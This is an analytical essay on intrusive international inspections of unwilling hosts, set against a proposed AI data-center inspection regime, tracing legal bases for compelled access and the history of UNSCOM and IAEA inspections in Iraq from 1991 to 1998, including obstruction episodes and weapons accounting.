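# Intrusive Inspections Without Willing Hosts: Iraq, the Chemical Weapons Convention and AI Data Centers

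## Consent, compulsion and the kinds of international inspection

An international inspection is a visit by officials of an international organization to a site inside a state to check whether that state is keeping a commitment, usually one about weapons. Nearly all inspections happen because the host agreed to them. A few have gone ahead in states that never wanted inspectors, or that had agreed years before and no longer wanted them. These cases are hard because a government with something to hide has the most reason to keep inspectors out. An international agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty, because its inspectors would have to enter data centers, the buildings full of computer chips where companies train AI systems, and some of these could be in states outside the agreement.

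Most of the history involves four organizations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants and also ran the nuclear inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) worked alongside it from 1991 to 1999 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* dates its first chemical weapons inspection to 9 June 1991. In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which inspected Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003. The Council was split over creating UNMOVIC. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003) gives the vote as 11 to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)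 conducts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has banned those weapons since it took effect in 1997.

### Why a state may refuse

A state may normally turn foreign inspectors away without giving a reason. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the UN on the "sovereign equality" of its members, which means that no government takes orders from another. France cannot inspect a factory in Brazil without Brazil's consent, however good France's reasons. Article 2(7) similarly denies the UN itself authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, which would usually include what goes on inside its laboratories and army bases.

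A group of states can write inspection rights into a treaty, but only among themselves. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Under the next two articles, if the parties mean to give an outside state a right, the law presumes that it assents until it indicates otherwise. If they mean to impose an obligation, such as accepting inspections, the state must accept it expressly and in writing, so a state that stays silent has not agreed to be inspected.

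The rule that a treaty does not bind outside states without their consent follows from the sovereignty and independence of states, according to the commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, though it is not absolute. When the drafters of a 1986 convention on treaties made by international organizations came to the matching article, they hardly debated the principle and argued instead over its consequences and exceptions, according to *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025). One exception, under Article 38 of the 1969 Convention, is that a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes customary law, meaning a rule that states generally follow because they think they must. A ban on using a weapon might become customary law, but a right of entry for one organization's inspectors, with its own forms and notice periods, is much less likely to, because states outside the treaty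 would have to behave as though they owed that organization access.

### The Chapter VII exception

The larger exception is in Article 2(7) itself, which preserves the UN's power to apply "enforcement measures" under Chapter VII of the Charter, the part on threats to the peace. Under Article 39, the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting a state's trade or communications. If it considers those inadequate, it may turn to armed force under Article 42. Article 41 does not list inspections among its examples, but the list is open-ended. UN members agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so an order to admit inspectors binds a state even if it opposed the order or had no seat on the Council and so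 no vote.

Even this power rests partly on consent, since states chose to join the UN, but that consent is thin. Iraq was an original member in 1945, and its government can hardly be said to have agreed then to the inspections of 1991.

Politics limits the exception more than law does. A Chapter VII decision needs nine votes and no opposing vote from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council seeks a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it acts under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself or a friendly state. The Council can therefore compel inspections only in states that have neither a veto nor a permanent member willing to use one for them.

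### Four kinds of consent

Whether inspectors get in, and on what terms, depends on whether the host consented case by case, in advance by joining a treaty, under threat, or not at all.

A state can consent to inspections case by case by inviting inspectors in. In 1991 Iran invited the IAEA to visit any location in the country, and the agency went four times over the following years. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, judged that these visits had very limited effectiveness because Iran and the agency agreed on the timing, sites and equipment beforehand. Members of the CWC can make similar arrangements by mutual consent to clear up a suspicion. A host gives up little sovereignty by inviting inspectors, and it can withdraw the invitation at any moment.

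A state gives consent in advance when it joins a treaty that provides for inspections. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for instance, promise not to acquire them and sign a safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The scope of that consent depends on the text. John Carlson, writing for the website 38 North about a possible future deal with North Korea, stressed that the IAEA's mandate can be as wide or as narrow as the parties make it. Advance consent is attractive because the host agrees to inspections before it is under suspicion, so a later refusal is a breach.

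North Korea showed how much consent by treaty is worth when a government changes its mind. It joined the NPT in 1985, and its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), inspectors soon found that North Korea's declared plutonium and waste did not match their own analysis, which pointed to undeclared plutonium. They asked to see two sites that seemed connected with nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded access, and North Korea refused again. On 1 April the agency's governing board found it in non-compliance and referred the matter to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply. In June 1994 North Korea left the IAEA. The agency maintained that the safeguards agreement was still binding, while North Korea held that it no longer had to let inspectors do their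 work. Inspectors stayed on from 1994 to monitor a freeze on some of its plants, but they did so under a deal between North Korea and the United States. When that deal collapsed in December 2002, North Korea ordered them out. Its legal consent had arguably never lapsed, but in practice inspectors could stay only as long as North Korea allowed it.

Iraq is the main example of consent under threat. It invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States had driven it out by the end of February 1991. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* (1991), a Chapter VII decision of 3 April, made disarmament under inspection one of the terms of a formal ceasefire that would take effect once Iraq accepted. Iraq's foreign minister replied three days later. The letter, available in Spanish as the UN Security Council's *Cartas idénticas de fecha 6 de abril de 1991* (1991), spends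 several pages attacking the resolution as an unprecedented assault on Iraqi sovereignty, then closes by stating that Iraq has no alternative but to accept. The speaker of Iraq's parliament used nearly the same words that day, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Saturday, April 6, 1991*. Five days later, in a letter that the United Nations later printed, the President of the Security Council described the acceptance as "irrevocable and without qualifying conditions".

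Resolution 687 was a Chapter VII decision, not a treaty, and it bound Iraq with or without its letter of acceptance. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles, but that rule helps a victim of aggression, and Iraq was the aggressor. Article 75 separately leaves room for obligations that fall on an aggressor state through measures taken under the Charter. Iraq's acceptance still mattered because it brought the ceasefire into effect and opened the way to practical arrangements, such as the exchange of letters on the inspectors' rights and immunities that came into force on 14 May 1991. Inspectors need visas, roads and someone to unlock the building, and a host is easier to hold to providing these if it has signed something.

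Iraq did much the same in 2002. After a new resolution warned of "serious consequences", Iraq's foreign minister replied in November that his country would "deal with" the text and was ready to receive inspectors. Ten days later he sent a second letter explaining why he thought the resolution was unlawful. The Congressional Research Service lists the first reply as an "acceptance", in quotation marks, which seems fair.

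Finally, a state can withhold consent, and it matters a great deal whether that state belongs to the agreement. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines non-compliance as a violation of a state's obligations under its own safeguards agreement, and an undeclared facility as one that the state had a duty to report. A state that never signed has no such duty, so it can do what the treaty forbids without breaching the treaty or hiding anything it had promised to show inspectors.

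### Types of inspection

Four types of inspection fit on this scale. Routine, special and challenge inspections rest on consent given in advance, and they differ in who initiates them and how much they surprise the host. The fourth type, imposed inspections, rests on consent given under threat.

In routine inspections, the IAEA visits places that a state has declared and checks the state's records against what is there. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, says that under the model safeguards agreement the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice in some cases and a week in the rest. The state may send its own people along, provided that they do not delay the inspectors. Ad hoc inspections are similar. The US federal rule for nuclear licensees, *IAEA inspections*, says their purposes include checking a state's initial inventory report and changes since that report.

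In a special inspection, the IAEA itself asks for more than routine visits allow because it is not satisfied with what it has seen. The model agreement requires notice "as promptly as possible", with no fixed period. Counts of special inspections differ, perhaps because the sources use the word "special" differently. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, from the start of 1992, reports about half a dozen in the previous twenty years. A later policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center lists only two attempts, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. On either count, the power was rarely used. It worked smoothly where the host was willing. Romania's new government asked the agency to look into plutonium experiments under the fallen dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and the results came back within about four months.

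The CWC provides for challenge inspections. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control, including places the host has never declared, to settle a question of possible non-compliance. The challenged state has to permit the inspection. The demand comes from another government rather than from the organization's staff. No other treaty that most countries have joined gives its members as strong a right to demand inspections.

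An imposed inspection takes place because an outside authority, in practice the Security Council, has ordered it. It can look much like a challenge inspection, with an equally unwilling host, but the host's legal position is quite different. A CWC member facing a challenge chose to join the treaty and holds the same right against its accuser. It can complain that the accuser is abusing the right, which the OPCW's Executive Council has to consider afterwards, but it can hardly complain that the right exists. Iraq had joined no such scheme. The inspections were part of the terms for ending a war it had lost, so its government could present each visit as one more act by the victors. Real missions do not always fit neatly into one category. Iraq was also a party to the NPT, and the IAEA routinely inspected its declared nuclear sites before the war. Kelley (2023), in a study for the Stockholm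 International Peace Research Institute, treats the IAEA's weapons work in South Africa, Iraq and Libya as legally outside normal inspection, under mandates that differed widely between countries.

### Four questions about any inspection system

Inspection systems that rest on the same kind of consent can still differ greatly in who authorizes an inspection, what the inspectors may see, who receives the information, and what happens if the host refuses.

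How an inspection is authorized determines how easily politics can stop it before it starts. A Security Council inspection requires nine votes and no veto. An inspection under the CWC requires one government willing to make an accusation, while the IAEA can act on its own doubts.

Inspection regimes differ in where inspectors may go and what they may see there. In Iraq, inspectors could choose sites themselves, in addition to those that Iraq declared. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can also reach any place, but "managed access" rules let the host shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. IAEA safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material it has failed to declare, but routine inspections are mostly of declared facilities.

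Every inspector learns more than the inspection requires, so hosts care about who receives the information. The final report of a challenge inspection goes to every member of the CWC, including the accuser. The accuser may also propose an observer, whom the host can refuse, though the report will record the refusal. The teams in Iraq answered to the Security Council, whose members had their own intelligence services and, in some cases, bomber aircraft.

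The systems differ most in what happens when a state refuses inspection. An IAEA finding of non-compliance goes to the Security Council, which may only repeat the request, as it did with North Korea in May 1993. Under the CWC, the Executive Council can recommend measures to the conference of members. Iraq was under heavy trade sanctions before the first inspector arrived, and under Resolution 687 the ban on its exports would end only when the Security Council agreed that it had disarmed, which any permanent member could block indefinitely.

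## The access inspectors won in Iraq, 1991 to 1998

The terms that Iraq accepted on 6 April 1991 put almost no limit on where inspectors could go. Resolution 687 gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its forbidden weapons and materials, including any ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM could add sites to Iraq's list, both for its own inspectors and for the IAEA's nuclear teams. The UN Security Council allowed 45 days for drawing up a plan and another 45 for Iraq to hand over the weapons, but the inspections went on for more than seven years.

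The May 1991 exchange of letters set out the inspectors' working rights. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN Secretary-General, listed twelve rights in his letter of 6 May, and Iraq's foreign minister agreed to all of them on 17 May. Inspectors could enter and leave Iraq without delay and move around it without advance notice. They could go into any site, above or below ground, and inspect several at once. They could copy records, interview people, take photographs from the ground or the air, install monitoring equipment and send samples abroad. UNSCOM had to tell Iraq which site it was inspecting, who led the team and roughly how many people were coming. But the letter set no minimum notice, so a team could announce an inspection at the gate.

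The UN Security Council stated these rights more bluntly on 15 August 1991, after Iraq had obstructed several inspections. In *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)*, it demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any area, facility, equipment, record or means of transport, and the right to fly throughout Iraq.

Resolution 715, adopted on 11 October, approved UNSCOM's and the IAEA's plans for long-term monitoring, which were meant to keep Iraq from rebuilding its weapons after the inspectors had destroyed them. UNSCOM's plan obliged Iraq to "accept unconditionally the inspectors" whom UNSCOM designated, so Iraq had no say over their nationality. Iraq called the plans unlawful and, according to the United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work, did not accept them until 26 November 1993.

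### Standoffs, 1991 to 1993

The first serious clash came between 23 and 28 June 1991, when Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep UNSCOM and IAEA inspectors from intercepting vehicles carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with large magnets. The Security Council deplored Iraq's refusal of access and had the Secretary-General send a high-level mission to Baghdad. By 5 July Iraq had promised inspectors immediate access to sites and the right to stop and search moving vehicles. International officials later seized the calutrons and supervised their destruction. The clash probably influenced the inclusion of the words "means of transportation" in Resolution 707, adopted six weeks after Iraq's promise.

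In September 1991 Iraq blocked the first UNSCOM team that planned to use its own helicopters. The White House press secretary, Fitzwater (1991), called this a clear violation of Resolution 707. On 24 September the Security Council announced that it considered a letter from Iraq to be an unconditional acceptance of the resolution.

On the same day Iraq was holding an IAEA team in a car park. The inspectors had found many documents on Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons, and Iraqi officials took some of them back. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, Iraq would not let them leave with it, and they stayed in the car park for four days. Iraq gave way after the President of the Security Council threatened enforcement action by Council members. The Los Angeles Times (1992), writing four months later, placed the siege at the Iraq Atomic Energy Commission but reported that it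 lasted three days and that Iraq kept the team out of the building. The UN's account, used here, is more detailed and seems safer to rely on. During the siege the Council stated that UNSCOM alone could judge which documents, sites and materials were subject to inspection.

The longest standoff at a single building began in July 1992, at the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad. UNSCOM had what it considered reliable information that the ministry held archives on forbidden weapons. Iraq refused entry on 6 July (5 July according to the Washington Institute), and the Council called the refusal a "material and unacceptable breach" of Resolution 687. The inspectors watched the building from outside. As their third week there began, Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, told Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, that he would admit "experts from impartial countries", according to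 The Independent's *Iraq offer on UN inspectors*. UNSCOM got in at the end of the month. The White House attributed this to threats of enforcement by Council members.

Aziz later gave a different account, saying that he and Ekeus had simply agreed on a suitable arrangement and stressing that the inspectors found nothing they had alleged. UNSCOM agreed that the archive was not there, but judged the evidence in the building consistent with Iraq having removed things during the three-week wait.

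Similar disputes went on through 1993. In January Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft, then relented after American, British and French air raids. In June it refused to let UNSCOM install cameras at two missile-engine test stands, and gave in after the Council warned of serious consequences. UNSCOM usually got what it had asked for eventually. Delay does little harm when the dispute is about installing cameras, but it can ruin an inspection when the team has come for documents.

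### Sensitive sites

Aziz pointed out in 1996 that, after the Agriculture Ministry case, 104 inspection teams had worked in Iraq without asking to enter another building of that kind. Inspectors began asking again in March 1996. The hour-by-hour account below follows Ekeus's log of the first incident, which survives in the Congressional Research Service collection. Times are in Baghdad time.

At about nine in the evening on Friday 8 March, a team arrived at the Ministry of Irrigation and a senior official refused to let it in. The inspectors secured the site. An hour later an Iraqi general, Amer Sa'adi, offered to let UNSCOM's deputy chairman enter with some foreign diplomats, but only to confirm that the building was the ministry. UNSCOM declined. In New York the President of the Council summoned Iraq's ambassador, and the members agreed to meet again the next morning if Iraq had not changed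 its position. At about half past seven that morning UNSCOM demanded that Iraq keep its staff out of the building. Sa'adi replied that he had authorised a normal working day, and the employees went in past the waiting inspectors. Ekeus and Aziz settled the matter by telephone around noon. Thirteen inspectors entered at half past two, with the right to call in more, and about 28 eventually took part. By the time they entered, the team had waited seventeen and a half hours, and the ministry's staff had been inside for the last seven.

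By Aziz's count, Iraq held up the same team at three more sites over the following week; the UN chronology lists five sites in all that month. Ekeus told the Council that the delay raised the question of whether Iraq had disposed of documents. He also thought the Council's unanimity had decided the matter.

Aziz answered that the team had arrived on a weekend, that someone had to find the officials with the keys, that some of these buildings involved national security, and that the same team had visited nine other sites without trouble. He also argued that nobody could have removed anything, because more than 50 inspectors with 16 vehicles had surrounded the building and UNSCOM's helicopters had photographed it, with only two short breaks to refuel. This is a good argument about missiles and launchers, which were part of what the team was looking for, but a poor one about paper, which an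 employee can burn or hide without leaving the building.

In June 1996 Iraq again turned teams away from sites that UNSCOM was investigating as part of a system for hiding forbidden items. On 12 June the Council unanimously demanded access in Resolution 1060, and the next day Iraq refused another team. Ekeus flew to Baghdad, and by 22 June he and Aziz had agreed on a joint statement, a programme of work and a set of procedures for "sensitive sites".

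Under these procedures, Iraq and UNSCOM agreed that inspectors could enter such sites but might have to wait first. Ekeus told Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war (*UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*) that the arrangement "implied some delay of access", but that inspectors kept control of the site during the wait by watching the entrances and exits and flying helicopters overhead. Iraq apparently also had to stop all movement inside, since UNSCOM later complained of Iraq's failure to "freeze movement". In the joint statement, UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. Ekeus had warned Aziz that without an agreement Iraq's isolation would grow and the Council might take further action.

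Iraq kept obstructing inspectors despite the 1996 procedures. In November 1996 it stopped UNSCOM from taking the remains of missile engines abroad for analysis, but let them go the following February. In June 1997 it interfered with UNSCOM's helicopters and again blocked access to several sites. On 13 September 1997 an Iraqi officer aboard an UNSCOM helicopter manhandled an inspector who was trying to photograph unauthorised vehicle movements inside a sensitive site. The procedures let Iraq ask inspectors to wait outside sensitive sites, and four days later inspectors waiting to enter another one filmed people moving files, burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a river.

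### Americans and palaces

In autumn 1997 Iraq challenged UNSCOM's right to choose its own staff. The Council was less united by then. Resolution 1134, which threatened Iraqi officials with a travel ban, passed on 23 October with ten votes, while China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained. Six days later Aziz told the Council that Iraq would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM. He gave them a deadline to leave and asked UNSCOM to withdraw its "cover" for the American U-2 surveillance plane that flew for it. Iraq suspected the Americans of spying, and later evidence showed the suspicion was partly right.

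The Council condemned the decision unanimously on 12 November and imposed the travel ban. Iraq ordered the Americans out the next day. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus that year, pulled out most of his other staff as well, leaving a few people to look after the premises. Russia then negotiated an end to the crisis without any formal concession to Iraq. All the staff, including the Americans, returned on 21 November, and inspections resumed the next day. The Minnesota Daily reported that the crisis had stopped inspections for three weeks, although most of the staff were out of the country for only eight days.

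According to a Washington Institute chronology, after 1993 the Council stopped declaring Iraq in "material breach" for obstructing inspectors because divisions had made it more timid. The October vote fits that account, but the November vote fits less well because all fifteen members supported a penalty, though a mild one.

Within days, Iraq opened a new dispute over "presidential sites", a label it had used in September and October to keep inspectors out of three places. In December Aziz told Butler that "presidential and sovereign" sites were closed to UNSCOM, and Butler reported to the Council that nobody had mentioned such a category before. On 13 January 1998 Iraq stopped a team led by Scott Ritter, an American, complaining that it had too many Americans and Britons, and Butler withdrew the team. Diamond and Leklem report in *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* that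 a week later Aziz told Butler the eight presidential compounds would stay shut and Iraq was ready for war if necessary. By then the United States and its allies were gathering a strike force in the Gulf. Kofi Annan, who had become UN Secretary-General in 1997, flew to Baghdad on 20 February and signed a memorandum with Aziz three days later.

### The February 1998 memorandum

The United Nations memorandum has seven clauses and fills barely two pages:

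1. Iraq reconfirmed that it accepted the Council's resolutions, including 687 and 715, and promised again to cooperate fully with UNSCOM and the IAEA.
2. The UN restated its members' commitment to respect Iraq's sovereignty and territorial integrity.
3. Iraq promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access". UNSCOM undertook in return to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about national security, sovereignty and dignity, much as it had in 1996.
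4. Special procedures would govern "initial and subsequent entries" to the eight presidential sites. A Special Group of senior diplomats and of experts from UNSCOM and the IAEA would make the visits, under a commissioner whom Annan would appoint. It would follow the inspectors' normal procedures plus some detailed extra ones, and its report would go to the Council.
5. Everywhere else in Iraq, UNSCOM's existing procedures would continue to apply.
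6. Both sides would work faster and more openly, so that UNSCOM could report sooner on whether Iraq had finished disarming, which was the condition for ending the ban on its exports.
7. Annan undertook to bring Iraq's wish for an end to sanctions to the Council's full attention. He did not promise any result.

Most of this repeated Iraq's existing obligations. The new element was clause 4, particularly its provision that diplomats would accompany inspectors to every presidential site. Sa'adi had wanted diplomats present at the Ministry of Irrigation in 1996, but UNSCOM had refused.

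The detailed rules followed in Annan's *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998) and left the important decisions with the inspectors. The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA would decide whether and when to visit a presidential site, and would choose the team's leader. The commissioner would choose when to notify Iraq of the visit and the size of the team, again with no minimum notice. At least two senior diplomats had to accompany each team, but only to observe and report. If an Iraqi official objected to the team entering a particular building, the team had to consider the objection but could then go in anyway. On paper, UNSCOM could still make a surprise visit to a presidential site, provided it could assemble the diplomats without being noticed.

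The Council endorsed the memorandum unanimously on 2 March and warned Iraq of the "severest consequences" if it broke its word.

### The visits to the presidential sites

The first results were good. In the second week of March, UNSCOM carried out a series of short-notice inspections at sensitive places outside the eight compounds, including its first visit to the Ministry of Defence, according to Leklem's *UNSCOM Completes First Inspections at 'Presidential Sites'* (1998).

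The Special Group was then in Iraq from 25 March to 4 April. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat and senior UN official, was the commissioner, and Charles Duelfer, the American deputy head of UNSCOM, led the inspectors. Leklem counts 20 diplomats and 88 UNSCOM staff, but Duelfer's figures reach 88 only if IAEA staff are included. Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998) contains both men's accounts of the visits.

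The accounts of these events differ in tone. Dhanapala found relations between the two sides correct and professional. Iraqi officials sometimes could not find keys, but they were often ready to break down doors, including steel ones. Aziz, the oil minister and Saddam Hussein's secretary attended, so disputes quickly reached someone who could settle them. The inspectors took soil samples, checked some documents and computers, and mapped the boundaries of the sites.

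Duelfer agreed that the mission had met its aims, but he stressed how limited they were. In eight days, his people looked briefly into about 1,000 buildings to learn what each was for, not to search for weapons. Iraq had had over a month to prepare. The buildings were largely empty, and the sites outside Baghdad had no documents or computers at all. Iraq said it had cleared everything out in case of an air strike. That was plausible, since the Americans had been preparing one, but Iraq would also have cleared the buildings if it had something to hide.

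The crowd of Iraqi officials slowed the work. They often outnumbered the inspectors five to one inside a building, and the convoys sometimes stretched for more than a kilometre. Iraq insisted that a diplomat be present in every building. The rules did not require this, and Duelfer saw that it would make surprise almost impossible on later visits. Some diplomats argued Iraq's side against the inspectors, although Duelfer thought this happened less as the mission went on.

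A dispute over aerial photography worried Duelfer more. Iraq refused to allow it, and while he insisted, the Iraqis stopped negotiating with his team and went to Annan's representatives, then to Annan himself. Annan backed the inspectors and Iraq gave way. But a host that can appeal to someone above the chief inspector has less reason to take him seriously.

The two sides also disagreed about whether inspectors could come back. Duelfer wanted 24 hours' warning of any change to a site's boundaries. Lieutenant General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, refused to put this in writing because it would imply a continuing right of access. Iraq maintained that it had agreed only to a limited series of visits. Duelfer left the request out of the signed note and reported that the question of continuing access was "by no means solved".

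### Whether the procedures gave rights away

Critics of both the 1996 procedures and the 1998 memorandum thought that UNSCOM had bargained over rights it already had. Ekeus recalled that every member of the Council except the United States and Britain welcomed his 1996 procedures. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time and later UNMOVIC, wrote that the Americans, some others and the Iraqis all saw them as a limit on the rights the Council had laid down. In 1998 Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader in the US Senate, complained that "it is always possible to get a deal if you give enough away". Some former inspectors thought the memorandum showed that Iraq was succeeding in its campaign to discredit them.

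Defenders of the deals compared them with the access UNSCOM was getting. Ekeus's teams had waited up to seventeen hours outside ministries and barracks, and he obtained a promise that they would be let in and that the site would be kept under watch in the meantime. Butler approved of the 1998 arrangement, and according to Diamond and Leklem he had proposed it himself in Baghdad in January. Inspectors had not entered any of the eight compounds under their new label, and the memorandum got them into all eight. Some American officials doubted that Iraq would cooperate, but thought that if it broke the deal, Washington would find it easier to win support for military action.

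On the text alone, the defenders have the better case, especially for 1998, when the memorandum and its rules repeated the old rights and left the timing to the inspectors. But the critics were right that in practice Iraq used each accommodation as the starting point for the next demand. The 1991 rules had no category of "sensitive" sites, but the 1996 procedures did. During the visits, Iraqi officials cited those procedures and argued that "presidential" sites, a category absent from the 1996 rules, deserved even stricter ones.

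Duelfer gave three uses for the 1998 mission: information that would make later inspections more focused, a better understanding of places that had aroused much suspicion, and a precedent for using normal inspection methods there. The first and third depended on going back, preferably without warning, but the UN chronology, which runs to July 1998, records no second visit to any of the sites. UNSCOM probably gave up little of practical value, because Iraq was not honouring the inspectors' right of access anyway, and it gained access to buildings that Iraq had already emptied. The 1996 procedures are harder to defend, because they let Iraq keep inspectors waiting outside a building, which gave it time to destroy papers.

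### The end of cooperation

The memorandum seemed to work for a few months. In May 1998 Butler reported that access had improved enough to lift the travel ban, and the Council welcomed the change. In June he and Aziz agreed on six weeks of work on the remaining questions. But Aziz had been telling UNSCOM since December that Iraq had nothing left to declare, and UNSCOM's experts kept concluding that Iraq had not proved this.

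On 5 August Iraq suspended cooperation with UNSCOM and the IAEA on inspections. In September the Council unanimously condemned this and suspended its sanctions reviews until Iraq reversed the decision. On 31 October Iraq ended all cooperation, according to Fox News' *Iraq Inspections Timeline*, and the Council unanimously condemned that too. Iraq backed down in mid-November under the threat of air strikes, and inspectors returned for a few weeks. They left for good in December, just before the United States and Britain began bombing.

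| Right on paper | Where it came from | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate access to any site | Resolution 687, the May 1991 letters, Resolution 707 | Iraq admitted inspectors to many sites without trouble. It held them off for over three weeks at a ministry in 1992 and for up to 17 hours in 1996, and it opened the presidential sites only in 1998, with a month to prepare. |
| Stopping and searching vehicles | Iraq's promise of July 1991, Resolution 707 | Iraq fired warning shots in June 1991, before its promise. In September 1997 inspectors still saw vehicles moving without authorisation inside a site. |
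| Examining and copying records | The May 1991 letters, Resolution 707 | Iraq detained a team for four days over documents in 1991. In 1997 inspectors filmed people burning papers at a site that they were waiting to enter. |
| Using UNSCOM's own aircraft | The May 1991 letters, Resolution 707 | Iraq blocked flights in 1991 and 1993 and endangered helicopters in 1997. In 1998 it let a helicopter land inside only one presidential site. |
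| Choosing the inspectors | UNSCOM's monitoring plan under Resolution 715 | Iraq expelled the Americans in November 1997 and took them back eight days later. It blocked Ritter's team in January 1998. |
| Sending samples and items abroad | The May 1991 letters | Iraq held back missile-engine remains for about three months in 1996 and 1997. |
| Long-term monitoring | Resolution 715 | Iraq rejected it until November 1993 and ended all cooperation in October 1998. |

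## What the inspectors in Iraq found and missed

Iraq's obstruction delayed the inspectors and deprived them of evidence, but they still destroyed a large arsenal, much of which had survived the 1991 air campaign. Coalition bombing damaged or wrecked most of Iraq's missile plants but destroyed no operational long-range missiles or mobile launchers, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006).

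### What they destroyed

The quantities below come mostly from UNSCOM (1998) and UNMOVIC. The nuclear figures and the weight of growth medium come from the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American defence research group.

| Weapons | Destroyed or dismantled under UN supervision | What Iraq left out of its first declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles with a range over 150 km | 48 missiles, 50 warheads (30 of them chemical), 9 mobile launchers, parts of a "supergun" | 85 more missiles and a project to build missile engines |
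| Chemical | About 38,500 munitions (22,000 of them filled), 690 tonnes of agent, over 3,000 tonnes of precursor chemicals, 426 pieces of production equipment | Production of the nerve agent VX, and equipment kept for later use |
| Biological | The Al Hakam factory, equipment from three other sites, about 17,750 kg of growth medium | The whole weapons program |
| Nuclear | 16 buildings, 600 tons of special alloys; one uranium mine sealed | Much of the program |

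Other tallies differ slightly. The Project on Defense Alternatives counts 57 missiles, probably because it adds nine anti-aircraft missiles that Iraq had converted to hit ground targets.

Destroying the chemical weapons took the most work. Iraq declared that it had filled about 130,000 chemical munitions between 1981 and 1991 and used more than 101,000 of them in combat. Of the 28,500 that remained in January 1991, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of some 22,000, mainly at Muthanna, the complex where Iraq had made its chemical weapons. Iraqi workers burned the mustard agent in an incinerator that Iraq had built from its old weapons equipment, and they broke down the nerve agents by hydrolysis, a reaction with water. The work ended in 1994, and none of the international staff was seriously hurt.

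The IAEA blew up Al Atheer, where Iraq had planned to build its bomb. Scott Ritter, whose team Iraq stopped in January 1998, judged in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000) that the agency had eliminated Iraq's infrastructure for making a bomb by 1995.

### How they found it

Inspectors started from Iraq's declarations, which soon proved incomplete. Documents were the best check on them, but Iraq had removed almost all the relevant papers from its declared sites before the first team arrived. Inspectors found what remained through luck and persistence. In 1992 a team visiting a state construction company noticed a diagram on the director-general's office wall that showed all the company's completed projects, including nuclear, chemical, biological and missile plants. In 1995 inspectors found the telephone directory of the commission that ran Iraq's military industries and used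 it to work out who reported to whom.

Material accounting checks whether everything a country bought or made equals what it used, lost, destroyed and still has. It worked best for Iraq's imported Scuds, the Soviet-designed missiles that Iraq had modified to fly some 650 kilometres. Iraq said it had imported 819, used up 8 before 1980, fired 516 in the war with Iran, used 69 in tests and fired 93 in the 1991 war. UNSCOM watched the destruction of another 48, and Iraq claimed to have destroyed the last 85 in secret. The supplier gave UNSCOM the serial numbers, and inspectors dug up the remains of 83 of the 85 engines. By November 1997 UNSCOM's commissioners were satisfied that they could account for 817 of the 819.

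The same method failed for missiles Iraq had tried to build itself, because no outside supplier had a full list. Iraq said it had melted down nearly all of the engine parts and showed inspectors 91 metal ingots as proof, but only 24 of them contained traces of missile parts. Inspectors could still use supplier records to expose a false story. Iraq claimed to have used up ten imported turbopumps, which feed fuel to an engine, in ground tests, but UNSCOM had paperwork showing that the pumps had reached Iraq six months after their supposed first use. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) sets out the accounts in detail.

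Iraq coached people before interviews, so inspectors questioned managers, technicians, guards and support staff about the same events and looked for contradictions. The contradictions rarely settled a question, but they showed inspectors where to look next.

Laboratory samples were strong evidence but easier to dispute. UNSCOM sometimes relied on one national laboratory, usually kept no reference sample and gave none to Iraq, which contested several results. The most serious dispute was over VX. In 1998 laboratories found traces of its breakdown products on fragments of missile warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with chemical agents. Iraq denied having put VX in weapons, and Ritter thought its argument appeared valid. UNMOVIC later arranged to give Iraq part of each sample, keep part for reference and use at least two laboratories.

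### The biological program and Hussein Kamel

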